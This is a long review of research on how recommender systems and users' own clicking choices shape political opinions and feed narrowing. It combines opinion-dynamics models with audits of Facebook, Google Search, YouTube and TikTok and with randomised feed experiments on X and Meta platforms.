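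However, the limit of −0.7 applies only at the end of a block, and a single click takes this user from −1 to −0.4. Suppose a block has eight items and the user gives up one click after each block that ends too far from −1.

| Block | Items clicked, out of 8 | Opinion after the last click | Opinion at the end of the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | −0.14 | −0.14 |
| 2 | 7 | −0.14 | −0.63 |
| 3 and later | 6 | −0.14 | −0.84 |

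From the third block on, the user passes their own test and keeps clicking on three-quarters of the items. Their opinion rises to −0.14 in every block and falls back just before they check it. It averages about −0.33.

Mollabagher and Naghizadeh score each user by the benefit from clicking minus the final distance from the innate opinion, with weights λ and 1 − λ. If every click is worth 1 and λ = 0.5, the user who always clicks scores 0.07, the one who stops scores 0, and the adaptive user in the example scores 0.30. If the score used the average distance over a block instead of the distance at its end, the adaptive user would score only 0.04, less than the user who always clicks. Shorter blocks or a lower tolerance could raise that score, but the benefit of the adaptive policy depends on when users check their opinions.

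Users' clicking policies also change the distribution of opinions across a population. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh simulated users with innate opinions spread evenly from −1 to +1 and gave each user one fixed recommendation, drawn from a bell curve centred on 0. When everyone always clicked, the final opinions resembled the recommendations. When everyone gradually stopped clicking, opinions returned to their original distribution. Adaptive users with a tolerance of 0.4 ended closer to their innate opinions than to the recommendations.

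### What such a user has to know and want

The adaptive user must remember their innate opinion and notice how far they have moved from it. Someone who compares their opinion only with last week's could miss a slow change. The personalised steering that Grünter and colleagues analysed moves people in small steps. If α = 4, a = 0.5 and everyone starts at 0, no single round moves people by more than about 0.11, yet they end up at +1. A user with a tolerance of 0.3 would react in the fourth round if they compared their opinion with their starting point, but would never react if they compared it only with the previous round's.

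The user must also want to keep their innate opinion. The score counts every change of mind as a loss, including one that follows from good evidence. A person with a mistaken view of vaccines would protect it by the same method as a person resisting propaganda. If the items a user avoids all come from the other side, the user builds their own echo chamber.

The platform in these calculations keeps showing +1 to someone who has stopped clicking. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh also simulated a platform that repeats its most successful item and tries a random one every 18 rounds. A new item could shift the opinions of users who were still clicking, and the adaptive users then clicked even less. Once the platform settled on one item, users behaved much as before. A platform that learned faster would probably move towards −1 to regain the lost clicks. The user's opinion would then not drift, but their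 feed would be one-sided.

### Friends who keep clicking

In *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025) later placed this user in a social network. The term b × x(t) now stands for the average opinion of the user's contacts, which influences the user even when they ignore the feed. The user clicks with a certain probability. Whenever their opinion is too far from their innate opinion, they divide that probability by a fixed number, and they never raise it again.

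Under these rules, if constant clicking would push the user's opinion beyond their tolerance, their clicking probability falls to zero in the long run. As long as the probability stays above some positive level, a streak of clicks long enough to take the opinion past the limit will eventually occur by chance and trigger another cut. The user with blocks of eight items could settle at six clicks because they followed a fixed schedule, but a user who clicks at random cannot settle at any positive rate. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh suggest studying users who can also increase their clicking.

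Even complete abstinence does not restore the innate opinion. Suppose again that a = 0.4 and b = 0.3, that everyone's innate opinion is −1, and that the platform shows everyone items at +1. All the others keep clicking and settle at −0.14. If the user who has stopped gives all of the social weight to these contacts, they settle at

(0.4 × (−1) + 0.3 × (−0.14)) / 0.7 = −0.63

Their opinion is 0.37 from their innate opinion, which exceeds their tolerance of 0.3 even though they no longer click on anything. Giving up the feed removes 57 per cent of the platform's effect on them, and the rest reaches them through their friends. An experiment in which a few people leave a platform while their friends stay could therefore underestimate the platform's total influence.

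The calculation assumes that the user has no influence on anyone else. This is reasonable for one person in a large, dense network, but not for many people who cut back together. In a simulation of 10,000 users who could all cut back, opinions ended up close to those in a population where nobody clicked. They still differed from the users' innate opinions, because people kept influencing each other.

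### Limiting influence to clicks in the Rossi model

Rossi and colleagues model a user who is influenced by every headline. They argue that this is a cautious assumption, because influence from read articles alone "can only result in a stronger bias on the opinion". Their own example can be used to check this claim. In it, the user has an innate opinion of 0.3 and weights a = c = 0.15 and b = 0.70, and the recommender shows its less favoured side 5 per cent of the time.

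The new figures below come from an approximate calculation, not from Rossi and colleagues. It keeps their clicking rule but lets an article influence the user only after a click. It also replaces the user's randomly changing opinion with its average, which should alter the results by less than 0.01. The results depend on what happens when the user does not click, so the table gives two versions. In one, the user's opinion drifts back towards their innate opinion, as Mollabagher and Naghizadeh assume. In the other, it does not change.

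| Feed | Every headline has influence | Only clicks have influence, with drift back | Only clicks have influence, no drift back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Mostly for the position | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Mostly against it | −0.30 | −0.11 | −0.32 |

User choice changes the effect of the random feed most. A user with opinion x clicks on a share (1 + x)/2 of the articles for the position and (1 − x)/2 of those against it, so the average opinion in the clicked articles is x. These articles don't pull the user's opinion in either direction, so the outcome depends on the innate opinion. A user who selects what to read therefore loses the moderating effect that a random feed has on a passive user.

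In the feed that mostly supports the position, two effects nearly cancel out. At an opinion of 0.58, the user clicks on 79 per cent of the supporting articles and 21 per cent of the opposing ones. The clicked articles therefore average 0.97 instead of 0.9, which makes the user more extreme. But the user ignores about a quarter of all articles, and each time their opinion moves back towards 0.3. Without this drift, the opinion rises to 0.64.

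Rossi and colleagues are therefore right about the random feed, where the user ends up further from neutral. For a feed that has correctly learned the user's leaning, they are right only if the user's opinion does not change between clicks. In either case, the recommender raises the opinion less, relative to the random feed, when clicks alone count (by 0.28 or 0.34) than when every headline counts (by 0.45). The user's own selection then accounts for much of what looked like an effect of personalisation.

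This does not hold when the recommender has misjudged the user and mostly shows articles against the position. The recommender's effect is then 0.41 with the drift back, slightly less than the original 0.45, but 0.62 without it. Selective reading thus offers little protection from a recommender that gets the user's opinion wrong, and may even increase the effect of the mistake. But the user who drifts back ends close to neutral, where small changes in their opinion could lead the recommender to correct itself.

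Adding random articles also helps less when users are selective. When the recommender shows its less favoured side 20 per cent of the time instead of 5 per cent, the passive user's opinion falls from 0.60 to 0.45. The opinion of the selective user who drifts back falls only from 0.58 to 0.51, because they ignore most of the added articles.

All of this depends on how quickly the user returns to their innate opinion. A user who returned faster would be harder for any feed to move. With Rossi's weights, each round without a click closes 18 per cent of the gap between the user's current and innate opinions, compared with 57 per cent in Mollabagher and Naghizadeh's example. Rossi's weights do not meet their requirement that a be at least b.

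### Users who train their feed

The users described so far ignore items to protect their opinions, but others do it to improve their feed, as many people report in surveys. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) gives the example of someone who would enjoy a cat video but skips it because they expect a click to fill their feed with cats. The choice depends on what the user believes about the algorithm, so two people with the same taste may click differently.

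Haupt and colleagues model this in two stages. In the first, a trial, a platform observes what a new user consumes. In the second, it recommends one kind of content from then on. In their example, majority, minority and mainstream content appear equally often in the trial. Majority users like majority and mainstream content, and minority users like minority and mainstream content. Users care twice as much about the second stage as about the trial.

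Users consume less than one item on average in the trial, so the platform has little evidence of their tastes. A minority user who consumes mainstream items whenever they come up gains about 0.33 points, but has a 20 per cent chance of consuming something mainstream and nothing from the minority category. The platform would then classify them as a majority user and recommend content they dislike, which loses them 2 points. The expected loss of 0.41 exceeds the gain, so the user skips mainstream content that they like.

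As a result, the two groups' records no longer overlap, even though both enjoy mainstream content. A researcher who studied these records would find two separate audiences and might conclude that their tastes were far apart, when much of the apparent difference would come from users' attempts to be recognised.

Haupt and colleagues show that these distortions can make people worse off. If the platform recommended mainstream content to everyone, nobody would have a reason to skip it, and users would be almost as well off as with perfect personalisation. Haupt and colleagues also prove that, in populations with two types of user, each person would do at least as well if everyone in their group clicked honestly. The platform in this model has the same goals as its users, so the harm doesn't require a conflict of interest.

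"Recommending to Strategic Users" proposes three remedies. The platform could assume that minorities are larger than its data suggest, so that minority users need to do less to signal their preferences. It could promise not to use clicks on mainstream content for recommendations, which would work like an automatic incognito mode. Or it could choose trial items that reveal more about users but that they are still likely to enjoy.

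Cen and colleagues give a case in which the user gains. Their platform classifies each user as liking horror films, comedies or everything. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone enjoys 80 per cent of horror films and 10 per cent of comedies.

| User | Clicks on | Platform's picture | Feed | Share of feed the user enjoys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Every film they like | Likes everything | Half horror, half comedy | 45% |
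| Strategic | Only the horror films they like | Likes horror | Almost all horror | About 80% |

The strategic user ends up with a much narrower feed and prefers it. The platform also gets more clicks. Critics who looked only at this feed could mistake the user's deliberate choice for a filter bubble.

The user's distorted clicks cause a problem when the platform changes its algorithm. Because the user never clicks on comedies, the platform would wrongly predict that a feed with less horror and more comedy would get no clicks on the added comedies. Cen and colleagues prove that such data can mislead a platform about an algorithm it has not yet tried. Even a richer set of user types, which normally helps, can reduce the platform's payoff. They recommend that platforms let users choose between several algorithms and give direct feedback, which would remove the reason to distort clicks. The same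 problem affects predictions about a more diverse feed that are based on existing click data.

### When impulses get in the way

Shirali calculates how much patience a user needs to train a feed. In this model, a deliberate side of the user decides whether to engage with an item, and an impulsive side decides for how long. The platform recommends whatever holds attention longest. For example, a person may want calm music while working but also be a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting. If they play the singer's songs whenever they come up, the platform has no reason to offer calm music.

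To change this, the user has to refuse songs they would enjoy, and the refusals pay off only later. When people with the same goal are too rare to change what the platform recommends by default, refusing is worthwhile only if the number of future items the user takes into account exceeds

R / (R − r)

where R is the reward from the calm music and r is the reward from the singer's songs. With R = 1 and r = 0.5, the user must look more than two items ahead. With r = 0.8 the figure is five, and with r = 0.95 it is 20. Training is therefore hardest when the tempting content is almost as good as what the user really wants. Users who look less far ahead keep engaging, and the platform goes on serving its own goal.

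A button for showing disinterest helps, even if pressing it is a slight nuisance. For example, if r = 0.8, the singer's songs hold attention twice as long as calm music, and the nuisance of pressing the button is 0.05, then the button reduces the number of items the user must look ahead from 5 to 3.25. It helps because the user can enjoy some of the singer's songs and still tell the platform what they want.

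X's "not interested" option is a button of this kind. Political posts that provoke outrage may resemble the singer's songs, since people spend time on them without being glad they did. But Shirali assumes that the platform correctly interprets users' behaviour and that users know their own rewards, and both assumptions are less safe for politics than for music.

### Which predictions survive

The four changes affect different results.

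| Change in the user's behaviour | Predictions that survive | Predictions that weaken or reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Only accepted items have influence | Feeds narrow, separate camps can form, and a learned feed makes many users more extreme | A random feed no longer moderates the user, and a feed that has judged them correctly adds less |
| Users click less as their opinions drift | Platforms still influence people through their friends | A repeated message no longer wins over the user |
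| Users unfollow, leave or look elsewhere | Networks can divide, even with random recommendations | A single feed has less power over opinions if the other sources are balanced |
| Users train the recommender | Feeds narrow, sometimes more than users' tastes would suggest | Clicks no longer reveal taste, and a narrow feed may suit the user |

The model of French political Twitter supports the first row. Its users changed their opinions only when they shared a post, yet ranked feeds divided them more than a chronological feed did.

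In the original model of Rossi and colleagues, if half the articles that reach the user come from a balanced newspaper, the articles' average position falls from 0.9 to 0.45 and the user's opinion settles at about 0.38 instead of 0.60. If the other source is a partisan channel with the same slant as the feed, nothing changes. So being able to read elsewhere weakens the recommender's influence only for people who use it to find different views.

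Selective attention does not always reduce the recommender's effect, as a variation on Chitra and Musco's example shows. Suppose people in the two opposed communities accept only one in ten of the posts that reach them through their ten ties to the other side. The ten ties then have the effect of one, and before the recommender filters anything, opinions settle at ±0.33 instead of ±0.05. If the recommender then removes nine-tenths of the ties, opinions move to ±0.83. Without selective attention, the same removal would move them only from ±0.05 to ±0.33.

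| Users | Polarisation per person before filtering | After filtering | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every post | 0.002 | 0.11 | 49 |
| Accept one in ten posts from the other side | 0.11 | 0.69 | 6 |

Polarisation rises about five times as much in absolute terms among the selective users, although the proportional rise is smaller. They have already given up most of their contact with the other side, so what remains does more to hold the communities together.

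## How much of the narrowing people choose for themselves

Some opinion models treat users as passive, while others let them choose. Data from real platforms can test parts of both assumptions. The main difficulty is that click records mix what the recommender offered with what the user chose, and each offer depends on earlier choices.

Counting clicks on recommendations can therefore overstate a recommender's effect. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) gives the example of a shopper who visits Amazon's page for winter gloves and clicks on a recommended hat. Without the recommendation, the shopper might have searched for a hat and reached the same page. Studies that counted every click on a recommendation estimated that recommenders generate 10 to 30 per cent of a site's activity, which is probably too high.

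The feedback loop causes a second problem. Suppose a user's feed starts balanced and the user is 1.5 times as likely to click on a post from their own side as on one from the other side. Each day, the recommender gives the feed the same mix as the previous day's clicks.

| Day | Own-side posts in the feed | Own-side posts among the clicks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 60% |
| 2 | 60% | 69% |
| 3 | 69% | 77% |
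| 4 | 77% | 84% |
| 5 | 84% | 88% |

The narrowing needs both the user's preference and a recommender that learns from clicks, so no fixed percentage of it can be assigned to either. If the user had no preference, the feed would have stayed at 50 per cent, and clicks would have stayed at 60 per cent if the recommender had not learned from them. Someone who studied only day 5 would miss this and conclude that the user adds very little to the narrowing.

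To separate people's choices from the platform's, some researchers record both what the platform showed people and what they chose. Others use bots, which are accounts run by software, because they know exactly how a bot behaves.

### What Facebook showed and what its users clicked

*Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook* (Bakshy, Messing and Adamic, 2015) covers 10.1 million US users who stated their political affiliation on their profiles. The researchers, who worked for Facebook, classed a news story as liberal or conservative by the average affiliation of the people who shared it, then traced how many stories from the other side remained at each stage. The figures below come from their summary on the company's website, *Exposure to Diverse Information on Facebook* (Bakshy, Adamic and Messing, 2015).

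| Stage | Opposing stories, liberal users | Opposing stories, conservative users |
|---|---|---|
| If random users had shared the news | 45% | 40% |
| Shared by the user's friends | 23% | 34% |
| Shown in the feed | 22% | 33% |
| Clicked on | 20% | 29% |

For liberals, most of the narrowing came from who their friends were. The ranking removed about one percentage point for each group, and users' own clicks removed another two to four.

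Bakshy and colleagues concluded that individual choices limited exposure to opposing views more than algorithmic ranking did. This was true of conservatives, who were 5 per cent less likely to see an opposing story than a like-minded one because of the ranking, and 17 per cent less likely to click on one they saw. For liberals the figures were 8 and 6 per cent, so the ranking had a slightly larger effect. The ranking partly depended on which websites users had clicked on before, so some of its effect came from their earlier choices.

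These figures support the common modelling assumption that people are more likely to click on views close to their own, but the tendency was much weaker than in some models. Under the clicking rule of Rossi and colleagues, a user with an opinion of 0.3 is 46 per cent less likely to click on an opposing article than on a supporting one. Under the same rule, the 17 per cent reduction for conservatives would correspond to an opinion of about 0.09, and the 6 per cent reduction for liberals to about 0.03. Real feeds may therefore learn a user's side more slowly than the feed in that model.

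The study cannot show whether posts influence people who do not click. Users clicked on only 7 per cent of the political and other serious news in their feeds, and Bakshy and colleagues point out that people may read a story's summary without opening it. Only 9 per cent of US users stated a political affiliation, and they may differ from the rest. The data also date from 2014 and early 2015, so they describe a much older ranking system.

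### Google results shown and followed

*Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (Robertson, Green and colleagues, 2022) used data from volunteers who installed a browser extension during the US elections of 2018 and 2020. The extension saved the search results on their screens, and the researchers also collected records of which results they followed and which sites they visited overall. Each news site had a score from −1 (shared only by Democrats in a Twitter sample) to +1 (shared only by Republicans). The table shows the difference between the average strong Republican and the average strong Democrat.

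| What the researchers measured | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| News in the search results | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| News results that people followed | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| All news sites that people visited | 0.206 | 0.134 |

The search results came from 276 people in 2018 and 459 in 2020, and the site visits from 333 and 688. Strong partisans on both sides saw similar results, and the small differences mostly disappeared once the researchers accounted for people's search terms and demographics. The gap was wider in the results people chose to follow, and widest in their browsing as a whole.

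With search terms taken into account, strong Republicans still followed more right-leaning results than independents did, but strong Democrats did not follow significantly more left-leaning ones. The pattern was similar for unreliable news, which strong Republicans visited more than independents did, although Google did not consistently show them more of it.

What these users read elsewhere was more partisan than what Google offered them. In an opinion model, these outside sources would not balance a recommender's influence, and could outweigh a recommender that was fairly neutral.

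Search differs from a social media feed because the user chooses the topic by typing a query. Robertson and colleagues recorded only desktop computers, scored whole websites rather than articles, and relied on volunteers. *Search engine effects on news consumption* (2022) found that a result's ranking mattered more than familiarity with its source when people selected news. It also found that visitors who reached news sites through Google were more politically varied than those who came by other routes, with a variance of 3.59 against 2.92 on a political scale from 0 to 10.

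### Bots that take over from YouTube viewers

*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) used real people's viewing histories to test what a recommender does when the user stops choosing. The histories came from a panel of 87,988 Americans whose desktop browsing the market research company Nielsen tracked from October 2021 to December 2022. The main experiment used 125 histories, 93 of them from people who watched a lot of far-right content. Because such histories make up only about 1 per cent of the sample, the researchers deliberately over-represented them.

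For each real person's viewing history, four bots watched the first 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about each bot. One bot then watched the next 60 videos in the history. Of the other three, one always took the top recommendation in the sidebar, one picked at random from the top 30 in the sidebar, and one picked at random from the top 15 on the homepage.

On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real person had. The gap was small for centrist viewers and grew with each far-right video in the first 60. For the bot that took the top sidebar video, each far-right video widened the gap by about 0.003, so 20 would widen it by 0.06, which is large compared with the 0.08 standard deviation of partisan scores. A smaller experiment with far-left viewers gave similar results. The moderating effect hardly changed when the bots for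 the 17 heaviest far-right viewers also subscribed to each viewer's three most-watched channels.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that recommendations play, "if anything, a moderating role". A YouTube account with a far-right history did not receive a feed as one-sided as the one in Rossi's model, which shows articles from one extreme 95 per cent of the time once it has settled on the user's side.

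However, the experiment compares a user who chooses with one who lets the recommender choose, and has no condition without a recommender. Suppose a homepage offers 15 videos, three of them far-right. A bot that picks at random will watch a far-right video one time in five, while a viewer who looks for such videos will pick one every time. The bot's viewing is more moderate, even though the homepage supplied every far-right video the viewer watched. The real histories may also contain many videos that people found through earlier recommendations, so the measured preference may include past effects of the feed.

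A second experiment measured how quickly recommendations changed when a viewer's interests did. Some bots watched 30 videos from a far-right history, then switched to a centrist one. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after another 30 to 40 videos, but a few still appeared on the homepage after 90. A longer far-right history of 120 videos made the homepage slower to change, but not the sidebar. In this experiment, recommendations could therefore adjust to a user's new interests if the user watched something else.

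The bots compressed months of viewing into two or three days, and YouTube may respond differently to people who watch at a normal pace. The results also apply only to YouTube after 2019, when the company changed its recommender to reduce views of borderline content and misinformation.

### Watching and skipping on TikTok

Short-video feeds leave less room for explicit choice because users do not pick from a list, and the time they spend on a video before swiping is also a signal for personalisation. Explicit actions still matter. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) cites an earlier audit in which Boeker and Urman found that following an account personalised the feed most, ahead of likes and watch time.

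Much of the feed does not depend on past behaviour. *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (2024) estimates from real users' data that 30 to 50 per cent of their first thousand videos drew on interests they had already shown. This could slow the loop considerably. If only 40 per cent of the feed in the five-day example followed past clicks and the rest stayed balanced, own-side posts would settle at about 56 per cent of the feed and about 66 per cent of clicks, instead of the feed continuing to narrow. But the TikTok videos that don't draw on past interests may not be politically balanced.

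Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026, *When 'For You' Isn't For You*) tested how much control users have over TikTok's feed. They built accounts with viewing histories focused on cooking, fitness or sports betting, then copied each history to new accounts and made the copies behave differently. In a first test with cooking videos, each account scrolled through 200 videos.

| What the account did with cooking videos | Share of cooking videos in its feed |
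|---|---|
| Watched them | 30.5% |
| Skipped them | 16% |
| Watched them, then marked them "Not Interested" | 4.75% |

Using the button made the feed statistically indistinguishable from that of an account with no interests. In 15 further runs across the three topics, the button worked significantly better than skipping in ten and about equally well in five. TikTok places it in the "Share" menu or behind a long press, so many users may not know it exists.

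The effect did not always last. When accounts that had been skipping videos began to watch them again, the topic returned in 11 of the 15 runs, meaning that these accounts saw significantly more of it than accounts that kept skipping. Among accounts that had used the button, it returned in five. Kaplan and colleagues call this a relapse, but a feed that follows the user's interests should respond to renewed watching. This is mainly a problem for people who are trying to give something up, such as betting, and watch a video in a weak moment.

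This evidence undermines the assumption of a fixed clicking rule, because different reactions to the same kind of video produced very different feeds. It also supports the idea that users can protect themselves by cutting back, as in Mollabagher and Naghizadeh's model. But the bots had no opinions that could change, and they rejected videos more consistently than most people would.

A second audit shows that the same behaviour can produce very different feeds. In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) ran 68 bots with US internet addresses for up to 16 days. Each bot watched, liked and bookmarked the videos that a language model matched to its assigned topic and stance. Of these bots, 32 began with 25 videos on a divisive topic and later engaged with cooking videos as well. Over 15 days, the eight bots assigned to US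 politics saw 5,117 videos on that topic. The eight assigned to the idea that the earth is flat saw 735 on theirs, the eight assigned to vaccines saw 126, and the eight assigned to climate change saw six. Cooking videos took over the feeds of the flat-earth, vaccine and climate change bots.

Since every bot followed the same rule, the differences between topics must come from the recommender or the supply of videos. Supply alone does not explain them, because hashtags about vaccines were about as popular as those about US politics. A model whose recommender treats every topic alike would not reproduce these differences, in which a user interested in politics might end up in a narrow feed while someone equally interested in climate change would not.

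Bots that engaged with only one side of US politics mostly saw videos from that side. Four other bots engaged with both sides, and roughly 85 to 90 per cent of their political videos with a clear stance opposed right-wing politics. Pecher and colleagues suggest that events in the US in January 2026 may have contributed. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* reports the opposite skew during the 2024 campaign, with more Republican content than expected. It compares this skew with what views, likes, shares and follower numbers would predict, to check that popularity was not the only cause. When bots engage with both sides equally, their choices cannot explain a skew.

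### Do people deliberately steer their feeds?

In the experiment reported in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, 657 participants used a music player that let them like, dislike and skip songs. The songs came in random order whatever the participants did. The groups differed only in what they read about the recommender before the second of two five-minute sessions. One group read that it gave more weight to likes and dislikes, another that it gave more weight to listening time, and a control group read neither.

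The first group liked or disliked 11.7 songs on average and the second 6.4, with the control group in between. Separately, half of the participants expected personal recommendations at the end. They gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than the others and skipped three more songs within the first five seconds. They also listened to each song for less time, which suggests that they gave up some immediate enjoyment to train the recommender on their tastes.

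Participants reacted differently to songs from the same pool because of what they believed about the algorithm, which is direct evidence against a fixed clicking rule. The same could happen on X, now that users can read its ranking weights. The experimenters' instructions may have prompted some of the change in likes, but that does not easily explain why people who read only about listening time used the like button less.

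Participants also answered an open question about whether they ever try to "talk" to their algorithm or hide things from it. About 47 per cent described doing so on the platforms they use, 28 per cent said they did not, and the other answers were unclear. Some ignored songs they liked so that they would not get similar ones, some used private browsing, and others kept several YouTube accounts. The percentages are uncertain because ChatGPT classified the answers and its results varied widely over ten attempts. The question also gave examples of steering, which may have encouraged people to say yes.

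The experiment supports the assumption about people's behaviour in the theories of Haupt and colleagues and of Cen and colleagues, at least for music. It does not show whether steering improves a feed or whether people do the same with political posts.

### Whether users or ranking drive the narrowing

One reading of this evidence is that users do most of the narrowing themselves. On Facebook, Google and YouTube, people chose more like-minded or more partisan content than the platform offered them. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* reports a similar pattern in news logs, where the largest category accounted for 37 per cent of recommendations but 69 per cent of clicks. Clicks were still more concentrated than recommendations after an adjustment for the smaller number of clicks.

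Ranking may instead drive much of what looks like choice. Facebook users clicked less on stories lower in their feeds, and the order of results influenced Google users. More importantly, each comparison began after platforms had been ranking content for years. Like an observer on day 5 of the example, the researchers could measure the latest step but not how the user's preferences or the feed had reached that point.

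The view that people choose the narrowing themselves has stronger support for Google Search, where users state what they want, and for extreme viewers on YouTube. It has weaker support for TikTok, where the same behaviour led to a feed full of politics but with almost no climate videos. None of the studies can rule out that small effects of ranking accumulate over years.

A ranking that narrows what people see may still broaden what they choose. *Algorithms vs. Peers* (2025) reports a large randomised experiment that compared content selected by an algorithm with content shared by other users. The algorithm showed people less novel content, but they engaged with it so much more that the content they chose was more novel overall.

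These studies measured what people saw or did but did not track whether their opinions changed as a result. They cannot show whether posts influence people who don't click on them, or whether users click less when they notice their views drifting. Testing the effect on opinions requires an experiment that controls the feed and surveys users. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* did this with a YouTube-like site where each video a participant chose affected which ones they could choose next.

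## What happened when real feeds were switched or re-ranked

Several research teams have changed the feeds of randomly chosen users and then surveyed them about politics. Because the users are chosen at random, later differences between the groups should come from the feed and not from the kind of people who prefer it. Most teams report their results in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. An effect of 0.12 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 55th percentile.

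### Switching X's ranked feed on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* in summer 2023, without X's cooperation. X users could choose between the ranked For You feed and a chronological feed of accounts they followed. The researchers recruited active US users through the survey company YouGov, assigned each person at random to one of the feeds, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks.

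Of the 4,965 people who completed the final survey, 1,206 had been using the chronological feed before the experiment and 3,759 the ranked one. Some people in each group had to switch feeds, and the rest kept theirs. The table shows the differences between those who switched and those who stayed, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Switching the ranked feed on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
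| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 (not significant) |
| Belief that criminal investigations of Donald Trump were unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 (not significant) |
| Index of all these political views | +0.12 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Among people who started on the chronological feed, 25 per cent of those who switched to the ranked feed called the investigations of Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 per cent of those who stayed. Switching the ranked feed off did not reverse such changes. The group that could switch it off was three times as large, so a small sample does not explain this. The estimated effect of switching off was 0.02, with a margin of error of only about 0.04 either way, which rules out a reversal of 0.12.

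### The accounts people went on following

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts that people follow. Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in both of their feeds. News organisations' posts made up 11 per cent of the ranked feed and 27 per cent of the chronological one, while political activists' posts made up 27 per cent of the ranked feed and 22 per cent of the chronological one. Conservative posts were also more common in the ranked feed, at 17 per cent against 15 per cent, and they made up a larger share of the political content there for both Democrats and everyone else. But the ranked feed favoured activists from the user's own side.

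People who switched the ranked feed on became more likely to follow conservative activists, by 0.18 standard deviations, but no more likely to follow liberal accounts. A chronological feed shows posts from every account a user follows, so these new follows would still affect what users saw if they switched back. About 24 of every 100 posts in their chronological feed would then have come from conservative accounts, compared with about 15 for people who had never left it. People who switched the ranked feed off kept following the same accounts, some of which they may have found through the ranking. In the terms of the link recommendation models, the feed makes a lasting change to the network.

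The evidence for this account is indirect. Nobody in the experiment switched the ranked feed on and then off again, so the researchers inferred the lasting effect from two different groups. The people who started on the chronological feed had rejected X's default and may react differently to the same posts. The researchers had lists of followed accounts for only 556 of these 1,206 people. The contrast remained when they adjusted for age, education and other characteristics, but they acknowledge that unmeasured traits such as a desire for control could contribute.

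X has changed its ranking weights since 2023, though in Li and Gao's simulation this hardly altered the order of posts. The 2026 audit with AI agents found a tilt towards right-leaning posts, as in 2023. None of the experiments described here repeated the on-off comparison with the newer ranking, so the feed's effect on political views could now be larger or smaller.

### Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election

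The largest set of experiments came from a partnership between Meta and outside academics. Of these, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) is the closest to the echo chamber question. The researchers used a Meta classifier to estimate whether each user leaned left or right, and scored pages and groups by the leanings of their audiences. In the summer of 2020, the median US user received 50 per cent of their posts from like-minded sources and 15 per cent from sources on the other side. Only about a fifth of users received more than three-quarters of their posts from like-minded sources. Politics made up 7 per cent of what the median user saw.

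For three months from 24 September 2020, Facebook moved all posts from like-minded friends, pages and groups lower in the feeds of a random half of the participants. The final sample had 23,377 people.

| Source of posts | Unchanged feed | Changed feed |
|---|---|---|
| Like-minded | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| Neither side | 25.6% | 35.9% |
| Opposing | 20.7% | 27.9% |

None of eight measures of political attitudes changed detectably, including affective polarisation, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on every measure, and seven of the estimates were no larger than 0.03. Users partly resisted the change by reacting to a larger share of the like-minded posts they still saw and a smaller share of the opposing ones, much as users with confirmation bias do in many models.

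Another team in the partnership, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), gave people on both platforms a chronological feed for three months (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*). These users saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but their issue polarisation, affective polarisation and political knowledge did not change significantly. The same group also removed reshared posts from the feeds of about 23,000 Facebook users for three months (Princeton SPIA, 2023). This reduced users' knowledge of the news by 0.07 standard deviations without detectably changing their political attitudes.

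Two more papers from the project appeared in 2026. In *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott and colleagues removed political adverts from the feeds of randomly chosen users for six weeks before the election. They found no detectable effect on knowledge or polarisation in samples of 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. In *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues cut posts from sources that repeatedly published misinformation by about 70 per cent. They too found no measurable change in attitudes, even among people who had previously seen a lot of such content.

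### The dispute over the Meta experiments

These experiments tested an altered version of Facebook's ranked feed. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta made 63 emergency changes around the election to reduce the spread of untrustworthy news, which Guess and colleagues did not report. Guess and colleagues had found 41 per cent less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Using separate data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that the untrustworthy share of news views fell by about 24 per cent after the election. They conclude that the emergency changes may explain a considerable part of the ranked feed's apparent advantage.

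This criticism is strongest against the claim that Facebook's ranking normally protects people from misinformation. It applies less directly to the finding that attitudes did not change. Both groups in the like-minded experiment kept a ranked feed, so the emergency changes probably affected both. But if the ordinary feed was more divisive than the one Meta ran that autumn, replacing it might have had a larger effect. Guess and colleagues had acknowledged that a different ranking system might have produced different results.

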